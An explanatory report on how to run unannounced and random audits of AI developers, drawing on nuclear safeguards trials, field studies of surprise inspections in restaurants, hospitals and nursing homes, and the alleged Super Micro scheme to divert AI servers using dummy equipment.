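They tested the method at a Westinghouse fuel factory in Columbia, South Carolina, in 1993. The IAEA sealed a computer and its keyboard in an aluminium box with an opening for the floppy disk drive. Every working day, staff inserted a disk with the latest changes, and the computer added the date. The factory also faxed the data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Over six months, the computer recorded about 2,700 entries on about 1,000 fuel assemblies. For assemblies made after February, staff made about 80% of the entries one day after the event and 15% three days after, mostly because of weekends.

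Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times between March and August. They unsealed the box, copied the new entries and used a program to list the assemblies still within their residence time. They drew a few at random and sealed them temporarily so that most of the measuring could be done on later days. On average, the inspectors identified the assemblies to check about three hours after arriving. On a typical visit, there were about 160 assemblies in store, 24 of them within the planned residence time. The inspectors checked about three of these for gamma rays and measured about two with a neutron detector.

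The declarations worked well, but the factory did not always keep assemblies for the planned residence time, which was seven days and later cut to four. It needed to ship its products, and it packed about 20% of the assemblies within four days, including 1.5% that stayed only one day. An assembly that leaves early may miss every possible inspection date, which breaks the first condition.

During a 1995–96 trial at the ABB Atom fuel factory in Sweden, inspectors got into the production area within 30 minutes. Each week the factory declared its plans for the coming week, and inspectors could check almost all its material, mainly by laboratory analysis of samples. According to Sanborn and Lu, the inspectors avoided the problem with residence times by following each customer's order as one batch. But the factory could have substituted material from one batch for that from another, and the inspectors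 lacked the resources to achieve an adequate detection probability. The trial's report still concluded that the approach was cost-effective and noted that the operator favoured it.

By 2014 the IAEA was using short-notice random inspections extensively at fuel factories, normally with a residence time of one to three working days. But a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report on enrichment plants argues that short-notice visits and advance declarations are no substitute for continuous surveillance. Both can miss material that an operator never declares and removes between visits.

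### Training runs and model versions

The method carries over fairly well to training runs, where it would work as follows:

1. When a run starts, the developer records its purpose, the chips it will use and a digital fingerprint of the starting weights in a log that it cannot alter.
2. It adds an entry whenever it changes the run, saves the weights, stops the run or lets anyone use the resulting model.
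3. It keeps the saved weights and the job's records for the agreed residence time after the run ends.
4. The auditor arrives on a random date, copies the log and draws some of the runs still within their residence time.
5. It compares those runs with their entries. It also picks some chips at random and checks that whatever they are running is in the log.

That last check, like picking racks and looking up their chips in the asset register, is meant to catch runs that the developer left out of the log.

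For model versions, the residence time should start when the developer withdraws a version, including one that only its own staff used. Otherwise the developer could use a risky version for a week, delete it and truthfully tell the auditor that no such model exists. Storing withdrawn versions is easier than storing fuel in a factory yard. Ten copies of a trillion-parameter model take up about 20 terabytes, which is little for a company with 400,000 chips.

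Substitution is a bigger problem here than it was in Sweden, because a developer can copy a set of weights in minutes and present it as something else, whereas a fuel assembly is heavy and stays in one place. The auditor can use the fingerprint in the log to check whether a stored file is the one the developer declared. To establish that the declared file was the one in use, the auditor also needs the records covered in "Getting the full records and checking them against the site".

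Chips need a residence time too. Baker notes that a treaty could require data centres and warehouses to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. An operator then couldn't keep claiming that it had just shipped the chips the inspector wanted to see.

The residence time also determines how many visits the auditor needs. Boyer and colleagues calculated combinations that would give a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of uranium from an enrichment plant:

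| Visits per year | Residence time |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days |
| 10 | 20 days |
| 14 | 14 days |
| 18 | 11 days |

In each row, visits multiplied by days comes to about 200. Operators prefer short residence times and inspectors prefer few visits, so Boyer and colleagues recommend between 10 and 14 visits.

For the invented developer, suppose the auditor sets a possible inspection date every 20 days, which gives 18 a year, and secretly draws 10 of them. A model version kept in storage for 20 days after its withdrawal will be there on one possible date, so the chance that a visit finds it there is 10 in 18, or 56%. If the developer keeps versions for only five days, about three-quarters of them will miss every possible date and so have an inclusion probability of zero.

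### Whether random dates help

Secret dates stop a developer from preparing for a visit, but it is less clear whether random dates also shorten the time a lasting violation goes unnoticed. Sanborn and Lu describe two analyses that reached different answers. Both considered an inspector who visits a facility, such as a store of spent nuclear fuel, in, for example, four months of the year and will probably discover any theft at the next visit. Canty and Avenhaus (1991) found that random dates could give a shorter average time to detection than regular ones. Sanborn (1992) found that, for a wide class of inspection plans, random dates were no better. The results differed because Canty and Avenhaus assumed that the thief had to choose when to steal before the year began, while Sanborn let him wait and watch before choosing.

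For example, suppose an auditor visits twice a year, always at the end of June and on 31 December. A developer that starts a violation on 1 January or 1 July can then go undetected for six months.

Now suppose the auditor tosses a coin and comes either at the end of April or around 20 July, which is 4 or 6.7 months into the year. A developer that must choose its starting date in advance can expect at most 5.3 months:

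- If it starts on 1 January, it has either 4 or 6.7 months.
- If it starts on 1 May, it has 8 months if the auditor has already been and 2.7 months otherwise.
- If it starts just after 20 July, it always has 5.3 months.

The best random plan is to pick a visit date between January and mid-August at random, with later dates more likely. This cuts the figure to about 4.4 months.

A developer that can wait to start a violation does better. If the auditor comes in April, the developer starts the next day and has 8 months. If not, it waits until after the July visit and has 5.3 months. Its average is 6.7 months, which is worse for the auditor than the regular visit in June. No random plan can bring the average below 6 months against this developer. If the visit comes after *t* months, a violation that starts on 1 January lasts *t* months, and one that starts just after the visit lasts 12 − *t*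 months. These add up to 12, so at least one of the two strategies averages 6 months or more.

Sanborn's assumption usually fits an AI developer better, because its staff see the auditors come and go. But a company that needs to finish a forbidden run before a product launch in March may not be able to wait. Both analyses also concern violations that stay visible until the next visit, as missing nuclear fuel does. A developer can pause a hidden training run for a visit it knows about, so auditors who come on regular dates might never catch it. Neither analysis therefore supports announcing visits where the evidence can disappear.

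An auditor may care more about catching a violation within a set time than about the average delay. Sanborn and Lu report that the best plan is then to divide the year into periods of that length and, when there are too few visits to cover every period, to inspect at the end of each with a fixed probability. Suppose a hidden run leaves traces for three months and the auditor tosses a coin at the end of every quarter to decide whether to visit. The auditor then has a 50% chance of visiting before the traces disappear, whenever the run starts and whatever the developer has seen so far. The tosses must be independent so that the developer can't work out that the auditor has used up its visits for the year.

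The auditor can toss all four coins in January and keep the results secret. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) found in one such game that the inspector's best strategy is the same whether the inspector plans the whole year in advance or decides along the way, even if the operator is watching. But *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) lists 36 models of the timing problem, which vary by who plans when, whether inspectors make mistakes, and whether the aim is to detect violations quickly or by a fixed deadline. An auditor should be wary of applying one model's answer to another.

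The IAEA's more recent work on planning random inspections relies heavily on how long traces last. In *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) calculate the chance of detecting misuse within *T* days of its start, where *T* is how long its signs remain at the site, and the chance that each site gets at least one visit a year. If the inspectorate has no other constraints, such as a limit on visits, they recommend the plan with the highest detection probability. They built prototype software for this purpose.

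If an auditor makes *r* visits on days drawn at random from *D* days, the chance that at least one falls while the signs remain is

1 − (1 − *T*/*D*)^*r*

Boyer and colleagues use this formula for an enrichment plant where undeclared cylinders would be connected for 19 days. They assume the operator would not cheat during the two-week annual inventory, which leaves 351 days. Thirteen visits then give a detection probability of about 50%.

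Suppose the invented developer carries out a secret 30-day training run at a site that the auditor visits on ten random days a year. If the run leaves no traces, the auditor has a 58% chance of visiting while it is under way. If the developer must keep logs of the run for 60 days after it ends, the chance of visiting during the run or while the logs still exist is 94%. Without those logs, the auditor would need 33 visits a year to reach 94%, so a longer retention period may be much cheaper than more visits.

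Random timing can also save money. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* (Lu and Teichmann) proposes fewer but more intensive visits at unpredictable times. Suppose every visit takes four days of travel and preparation, and inspectors find 30% of violations in two days of checking and 60% in five. Twelve monthly visits with two days of checking each take 72 days. If inspectors instead have a 50% chance of visiting each month and check for five days when they do, the visits take 54 days on average, and a violation in any given month still has a 30% chance of being detected.

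### Getting through the door

A right to arrive unannounced is of little use if nobody at the site can let the auditor in. Curtis and colleagues list reasons for delay that may be real or invented: the official escort hasn't arrived, the right staff are away, the visitors need safety training, or the guards don't know the rules. The auditor can deal with most of these in advance by completing the training for every site each year and having the developer name someone on every shift who can admit and escort visitors. The contract should set a maximum waiting time, and the auditor should record the cause and length of every delay.

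The law can also make surprise visits difficult. Some countries require a government official to be present at every nuclear inspection, and the official may work far away. According to the IAEA, several have changed their laws, and a plant employee can stand in until the official arrives. The agency also recommends trial visits to find such obstacles. For an AI audit, the likely obstacle is a rented data centre, where the landlord has to agree to surprise visits before the developer moves in.

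Remote sites require longer notice. The IAEA guide mentions a uranium mine where inspectors need a chartered flight and a four-wheel-drive vehicle, so notice is typically longer than a day. A visa application can also reveal a trip weeks ahead. The auditor should therefore have staff who live in the country or already hold multiple-entry visas, and should not let the developer book the hotel.

Inspection dates can leak from the auditor's own office. Experts who advised the IAEA in 1991 raised practical concerns about keeping inspection plans confidential and about how random inspections affect inspectors' morale. One solution is to use a computer program each morning to determine whether to visit that day. The date can't leak in advance because it hasn't been chosen, but some inspectors must always be ready to travel.

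### Visiting several sites at once

Once the auditor visits the first site in a series, staff at every other site know they could be next. If the auditor draws eight of the invented developer's 40 sites and visits one a day, the last site has had a week to prepare. The developer can also move racks from a site that has passed to one that is short of chips, so that the auditor counts the same equipment twice.

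The nuclear version of this trick is called borrowing, and the IAEA tested a remedy in Canada in the 1980s. For four years, inspectors checked the stocks of unused uranium at four processing plants and many reactors at or near the same time. When the dates could not match exactly, they covered the gap with other measures, including unannounced inspections. Sanborn and Lu report that the simultaneous checks took about eight extra inspection days a year, whereas verifying every transfer between the plants would have taken 250 to 1,000. The trial largely overcame the logistical problems, although Petit, a French expert, had earlier dismissed simultaneous inspections as impractical. In South Korea in 1989, a similar arrangement for one fuel factory and eight reactors roughly halved the inspection work at the factory.

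Visits must be close enough together that the developer can't move or change what is being checked between them. Moving racks takes days, so an auditor can count chips at two sites on consecutive days. A developer can change settings or move files in minutes, so checks on them have to begin at the same time.

Eight full teams would be expensive, but the auditor doesn't need them on the first day. It can send two people to each site to copy the logs, photograph the racks and seal the storage, much as the inspectors at Westinghouse sealed fuel assemblies and measured them later. One specialist team can then go from site to site. Until the team arrives, someone has to watch the doors at each site. In a design that Baker offers as an illustration, not a recommendation, inspectors check whatever leaves a room or building during a visit, in case staff carry chips out of a room the inspectors haven't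 reached yet.

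## What field studies show about unannounced and random inspection

The nuclear field trials showed that surprise visits are workable but did not measure how much more inspectors find by arriving unannounced. Researchers have measured this in restaurants, food factories, hospitals and nursing homes, and their results at first seem to conflict.

### Restaurants and food factories

Many restaurants in Las Vegas share a casino, hotel or shopping mall, and a health inspector often checks several of them in one visit. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building, and they have an average of 84 minutes before their turn. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and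 early 2020.

Restaurants received 21% more demerits when they were inspected first, with a margin of error from about 8% to 34%. Inspectors also cited them for 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning.

The main weakness is that inspectors chose the order themselves. If they tended to start with the kitchen that looked worst that day, the same pattern would appear. Makofske got similar results after allowing for each restaurant's previous score, and somewhat smaller ones when he looked only at inspectors who had not done the restaurant's last inspection. Tiredness late in a shift did not explain the difference. But none of these checks can rule out that inspectors reacted to something they saw on the way in.

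His earlier study of Los Angeles County, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (2018), found a smaller effect. Surprise inspections detected 7.75% more violations than expected ones. The county recorded only the date of each inspection, so Makofske could not tell which restaurant in a building was inspected first. He had to count some surprise inspections as expected, which probably made the difference look smaller.

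The gap was much larger in Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, compared 2,929 announced inspections with 828 unannounced ones. Inspectors found faults serious enough to require correction in 6.7% of the announced inspections and 16.4% of the unannounced ones. However, plants were not randomly assigned to the two types of inspection. If inspectors saved surprise visits for plants they already distrusted, some of the gap reflects worse conditions at those plants rather than the effect of surprise.

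### Hospitals and nursing homes

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) has the strongest design. The researchers randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspection. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its management and let it assume that inspectors would arrive two days before the meeting. The inspectors arrived when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier than expected at the other 12.

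Across 16,202 measurements, hospitals inspected without notice fell short on 4.0% and hospitals given notice on 3.5%. After adjustment, the failure rate was 0.6 percentage points higher in the hospitals without notice, with a margin of error from 1.3 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits were no more effective than announced ones at detecting quality problems.

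That conclusion is a little too firm. Only 3.5% of measurements are failures, so an increase of 0.6 percentage points means about 17% more failures, close to the 21% increase in demerits in Las Vegas. The trial can rule out the doubling of failures that its designers expected, from 5% to 10%, but it cannot distinguish between no effect and one as large as Makofske found.

The trial was less precise than planned because results within a hospital resembled each other more than expected. The designers had assumed a correlation of 0.01, but it was 0.11. With about 700 measurements per hospital, this raises the divisor described earlier from 8 to 78. The 16,202 measurements therefore gave about as much information as 200 independent ones, instead of the 2,000 the designers had expected.

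The warned hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because everyone had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect any hospital's accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have chosen to do nothing, although they found no evidence of an agreement to do so.

*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reviewed the literature and found only three relevant articles. Inspectors then visited Dutch nursing homes unannounced and returned later for an announced visit. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave a better picture of the care residents received. Announced visits worked better for judging how a home was organised. The fixed order of the visits weakens the comparison, because a home could correct problems before the second visit and returning inspectors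 already knew where to look.

An Australian trial found a similar split. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) reports that 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices received two days' notice of a survey instead of the usual four months or a year. More of them missed the accreditation threshold than in their previous survey, mostly because of lower marks for clinical care, while marks for administration hardly changed. The organisations may have volunteered, and the trial had no randomly chosen comparison group.

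Hinchcliff and colleagues also describe a 1996 study of American childcare centres, which suggests that the average effect can hide a large effect at some sites. Inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of centres that had had an announced inspection in the previous six months. Good centres did as well as before, but poor ones did even worse. Chance alone would have tended to raise the poor centres' scores, since an unusually bad score is usually followed by a better one.

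### Surprise inspections of drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually gave foreign drug factories advance notice of inspections, often of several weeks, according to Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad*. In 2014 it began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India. Newsweek (2019) reports that the official arranging them booked inspectors' travel through the American embassy because staff at the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

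The FDA paused the pilot in 2015 and restarted it in 2021 with money from Congress, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Visits resumed in India in March 2022 and began in China in July 2023. By May 2024, inspectors had made 114 pilot visits in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced (NSF, *US FDA*, 2025).

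These figures show that an agency can run such visits on another continent, but not how much more inspectors find on them. The Indian numbers would give only a rough answer even if the FDA had chosen at random which 20 factories to warn. If a fifth of the inspections in each group led to serious findings, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 percentage points.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would extend unannounced inspections beyond India and China and cover makers of food as well as medical products. It did not say how many it would carry out, according to Food Safety News' *FDA plans to increase inspections of foreign facilities* (2025). The agency makes about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in 90 countries. In an order published the same month, the president told the FDA to improve its risk-based inspection of overseas drug plants by August.

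Choosing plants by risk makes the effect of surprise hard to measure from routine inspection results. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the FDA ranks more than 4,000 drug plants by risk and inspects those near the top. During the pandemic the agency announced its visits, yet the share that led to serious findings roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, from 14% at domestic plants and 9% at foreign ones. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, researchers found that the choice of plants explained the rise better than advance notice did. The plants that the FDA inspected were nearly twice as likely to have a history of problems as those it did not inspect.

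### When surprise makes a difference

A simple explanation for the mixed results is that surprise matters when staff can repair or hide a fault before the inspector sees it. Staff can start washing their hands in a minute, but they cannot replace the plumbing in an hour. Makofske and the Finnish researchers both recorded separate kinds of fault, so their data allow a test:

| Fault | Place | Rate in surprise inspections relative to expected ones |
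|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as handwashing | Las Vegas | 1.26 |
| All quickly fixable faults, including dirty surfaces | Las Vegas | 1.18 |
| Equipment, plumbing and pests | Las Vegas | 1.05 |
| Failure to display the last inspection report | Finland | 11.7 |
| Hygiene in food storage | Finland | 9.2 |
| Maintenance of buildings | Finland | 3.1 |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | Finland | 2.2 |

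The explanation fits the Las Vegas results well. Unannounced inspection made a substantial difference for faults that staff can correct quickly and almost none for other faults.

The Finnish results follow the expected order, but the difference between announced and unannounced inspections was larger than expected for faults that are slow to fix. Serious faults in building maintenance were three times as common in unannounced inspections as in announced ones, although plants had still not corrected 36% of such faults by the follow-up inspection. Inspectors may have made more surprise visits to bad plants, which would raise every figure in the table, or plants given notice may have had enough time for some repairs. The Finnish data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

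The explanation also doesn't fit Denmark, where inspectors checked patient care as well as organisation, and hospitals could have tidied up much of what they checked. For notice to change what inspectors find, a place must have a reason to prepare as well as the time. It must also have something wrong with it, as the childcare study suggests. Finnish dairies, which had better grades than the meat and fish plants, fit this only partly. About two-thirds of their inspections earned the top grade with or without notice, but inspectors found serious faults in 5.5% of unannounced inspections, which was only five inspections, and in 2.7% of announced ones.

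An unannounced inspection can still be predictable. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied American nursing homes, which are never told the date of an inspection in advance but can expect one about once a year. About 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Using daily payroll records and patient assessments, Gandhi and colleagues found that homes reduced staffing and care after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached, and that patients were more likely to die while staffing and care were reduced.

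Staffing takes weeks to change, so an hour's warning would not help a nursing home that was short of nurses. But the home can predict inspections months ahead from the calendar. It is therefore useful to compare how long a fault takes to fix with how far ahead the company can foresee a visit, whether from a warning, the calendar or anything else.

Gandhi and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate the effect of making nursing home inspection dates unpredictable. With the same number of inspections, the lives saved by the threat of inspection would rise by 10%, as much as from 10% more inspections. Regulators would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week, because some homes would wait longer for a visit. No regulator has tested these predictions by assigning homes to random dates.

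Staff can change their behaviour once a surprise visit begins. Hinchcliff and colleagues describe a study of 1,984 American hospitals in which patients admitted during the week of an unannounced inspection were slightly less likely to die than those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The inspectors probably saw better care than usual. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore draw most of its sample of decisions and logs from the weeks before it arrives.

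### Random audits and the chance of an audit

Other studies chose at random where to send auditors. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) covers more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would check their project, while the others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. Engineers then independently estimated what each road should have cost. The share of spending they could not account for was 8 percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

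Olken's experiment shows that the prospect of an audit can deter theft even when everyone knows the auditors are coming. Roads suit this test because a village cannot easily add missing gravel after finishing one. But the experiment compared audit probabilities of 4% and 100%, so it does not show the effect of a probability like 25%, which is closer to what an AI auditor could manage.

California's safety agency randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (*Science*, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that it inspected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs.

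Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time. They attribute most of the difference to officials' fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties.

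The Californian and Brazilian studies are both limited because their comparison groups were in the same lottery as the inspected groups. The studies therefore measure the effect of being inspected beyond any effect of the risk of inspection. They would miss any deterrent effect that the lottery had equally on everyone in it.

The three studies are good evidence that inspections change behaviour, but none compared random selection with risk-based selection, so they don't show that random visits catch more violations than visits chosen by risk. The case for random selection still depends on the arguments in "Choosing which sites, models and teams to inspect".

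### What this means for AI audits

The checks in an AI audit differ in the same way as those in a kitchen or a hospital:

| Check at an AI developer | Closest case | Likely value of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs, access permissions and safety settings | Handwashing in Las Vegas | High |
| Whether staff follow the release procedure on an ordinary day | Clinical care in Australia | High if a bad result has consequences |
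| Staff and computing power assigned to safety work | Staffing in American nursing homes | Low for one visit, but unpredictable dates matter |
| Number of racks, cooling and power equipment | Plumbing in Las Vegas | Low if the warning is only a few hours |
| Organisation, responsibilities and training | Organisation of Dutch nursing homes | Low |

The third row is easy to overlook. If auditors come every January, a developer could move engineers to its safety teams in November and move them back in February. The engineers would be doing safety work when the auditor counted them, but the count would overstate the size of those teams for most of the year.

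Files do not fit neatly into the table. Although they resemble slow hospital paperwork, surprise is valuable when inspecting them unless an advance declaration has already fixed their contents.

Advance notice can also be useful. Dutch healthcare inspectors come unannounced where possible but may announce a visit when they need patient files or particular people to be available, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. An AI auditor could copy logs and settings on a surprise visit and book interviews with specific engineers for the following week.

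These studies mostly concern everyday failings and petty theft. A developer hiding a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars has more to gain from preparation than a restaurant with a dirty counter, and more people to help with it. The Las Vegas percentages should not be used to estimate how likely an auditor is to catch such a run.

### A trial with AI developers

A trial could replace these comparisons with direct evidence. There are too few large developers to assign whole companies to surprise or announced inspections, so the trial would have to randomise teams or sites within each company. It could borrow the Danish method by giving every team a date and visiting half of them early. Teams that work closely together should get the same treatment, since a surprise visit to one would warn the others. *How much does effective health facility inspection cost?* describes a Kenyan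 trial that grouped neighbouring clinics in the same way, into 273 "health markets", and assigned each market as a unit.

Suppose that 10% of safety decisions are defective when a team has had notice and 15% when it has not. If the auditor reads 20 decisions per team and the correlation within teams is 0.2, the trial would need about 165 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented developer has only 60 teams, so the trial would need six companies of that size. Visiting each team twice, once with notice and once without, would reduce the number of teams needed because each team would serve as its own comparison. The order of the two visits should be random, since the first may change how the team behaves.

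The trial should record quick and slow faults separately, and the reviewers who grade the evidence should not know which teams had notice. The trial should also count failed visits. In Kenya, 468 visits did not lead to a completed inspection, for instance because the clinic was closed. If surprise visits fail more often than announced ones, leaving out the failures would make surprise look more useful than it is.

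An AI trial can also measure what a developer changes between notice and inspection, which a restaurant study cannot. At the moment of notice, software could copy the job logs, permissions and review files into storage that neither side can open until the visit is over. Comparing the copy with what the auditor later finds would show the changes. But a developer that knows about the copy has less reason to tidy up, so the trial would understate the value of surprise in audits that don't make such a copy.

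The results must have the same consequences as those of a real audit, or the trial will repeat the Danish problem. This will be difficult to negotiate, because a developer will join more readily if nothing depends on the outcome. The auditors' pay should also be the same for both kinds of visit, because the Gujarat experiment in "Who controls the sample, who pays the auditor and who can compel entry" shows that who pays an auditor can affect what it reports.

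Measuring deterrence requires a separate experiment modelled on Olken's. The auditor would tell some teams that they have a 10% chance of being audited in the coming quarter and others that they have a 50% chance, then audit them at those rates. At the end of the quarter, separate reviewers would examine a random sample of decisions from every team, audited or not. Without this review, the trial would provide no information about the unaudited teams, where deterrence has to work.

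## Getting the full records and checking them against the site

An auditor learns little from a surprise visit to a randomly chosen team if the team's manager picks the files. The auditor needs the whole set of records, or at least a complete index of them, and should choose at random which ones to read. It then has to check that the records match the machines and people at the site.

### Why the auditor needs every record

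Suppose a team made 100 safety decisions last year and skipped the required review in 20 of them. If the manager chooses which 30 files to hand over, all 30 can show the review, because 80 of the 100 do. If the auditor instead draws 30 of the 100 at random, the chance that all 30 show the review is about 1 in 3,300.

Complete records also show how many times the developer ran a test. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities varies with the wording of the questions, and it has a 10% chance of scoring below the danger line on each run. After ten runs, the chance of at least one score below the line is 65%, and the developer can file that score and abandon the rest. The auditor therefore needs the results of every run, including failed and abandoned ones. Every test run uses chips, so the auditor can check the job log for runs whose results are missing.

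An auditor can find some faults only by comparing two sets of records. For example, a release approval dated 3 March may cite a safety test that, according to the job log, ran on 5 March. An auditor who had the approvals but not the job log would miss this.

An auditor with full access doesn't have to read or copy every record. It can search the records on the developer's own machines, draw a sample from the index and read only that sample. It should also test whether the set is complete, much as it tests the lists of sites and chips. For example, if the latest incident report is number 212 and the folder holds 205 reports, seven are missing.

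Which records the auditor needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Records to obtain in full | What to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded the limit | Job logs; decisions that allocate computing power to projects | Chip-hours, electricity readings, saved weights |
| The developer tested every model before anyone used it | All evaluation results, including failed, repeated and abandoned ones | Job logs of the tests; the date of each model's first use |
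| No model went out without a safety review | Release decisions and every exception | Change history of the models in use; interviews |
| Staff handle incidents as the policy requires | Incident reports, including those that staff closed or downgraded | Security alerts, customer complaints, messages from the same day |
| Only approved staff can reach the model weights | Access logs and lists of permissions | Staff lists, including people who have left |
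| Safety teams have the promised number of people | Staff lists for every month | Payroll, contractors' invoices |

Exceptions can make a company look more careful than it is. If all 50 releases in a year complied with the policy, but 12 did so under an exception that waived the safety review, only 38 had a review.

### The Super Micro case

Inspectors who visit in person can still be deceived about whether the equipment matches the records. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China without the required export licences. The men were associated with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds such servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

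The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme, in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use. The servers travelled through Taiwan to the company, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

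As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds. They also allege that Chang helped the buyer manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers.

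The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, or non-working replicas, where the buyer claimed to be storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. In December, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded them removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. The real servers had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

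Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export controls, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

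Sun has pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang are still unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of company policy, and Super Micro's chief executive later argued that the men had deceived the company too. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry is also investigating and complained in November of limited cooperation from Super Micro, which the company disputes.

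### Checks that would have exposed the dummies

An inspector who only counted boxes could have found the right number. Checking serial numbers would have helped only if the inspector chose them on the spot. Given a list of ten numbers a day ahead, someone could use a hair dryer to remove those servers' stickers and put them on ten dummies. When the inspector chooses the numbers in the warehouse, every missing server needs its own dummy with the right sticker. If 10,000 servers are missing and only 3,000 have labelled dummies in their place, the chance that five numbers drawn at random from the 10,000 all have a dummy is about 0.2%.

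A dummy costs far less than a server, so a determined smuggler could make one for each server. The inspector should therefore have the chosen machines unpacked and switched on. The alleged replicas would have failed this check, but a more careful forger could put a cheap computer inside the case that displays a false list of chips.

Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity, called attestation, is harder to fake. An advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A recording of an earlier answer won't pass the check because the number is new each time.

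However, a computer inside the dummy could forward the number over the internet to the real chip in China and return its answer. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from every network first, or can time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than 300 km away.

Boxed servers use no power, so electricity bills could not have tested the claim that the servers were in boxes, but they could have cast doubt on the leases. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000 (an illustrative figure), $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, these need 65 megawatts. An auditor could have asked the landlords whether the leases were real and the utilities whether the buildings had that much power. If the buyer later said the servers were running, the auditor could have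 checked this against the meter readings.

Surveillance footage would have been even more direct. An audit contract can require a site to save camera footage recorded during the notice period and let the auditor choose which hours to watch.

None of these checks helps if the auditor is part of the scheme, so it matters who appoints the auditor.

### Sampling chips by serial number

Avellar and Grunewald propose several procedures that the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could use to check exported chips within about a year. Their ratings show how much they expect from each:

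| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a random sample of chips through shipping documents | Low | Forged documents |
| Visiting the site | High | Cost; staged equipment |
| Watching the site through fixed cameras | Medium | False video |
| Directing staff through the site by live video | Medium | False video |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back | High | Swapped serial numbers; replicas |
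| Timing each chip's answer to a distant server | High | Manipulated delays; no use for chips in storage |

Before a visit, the site sends the inspector an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of its guides. The inspector checks the guides' identity on arrival, then looks for a random sample of the listed chips, tests whether the equipment works and examines the stickers for signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming with attestation of a powered-on chip. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports because of the cost.

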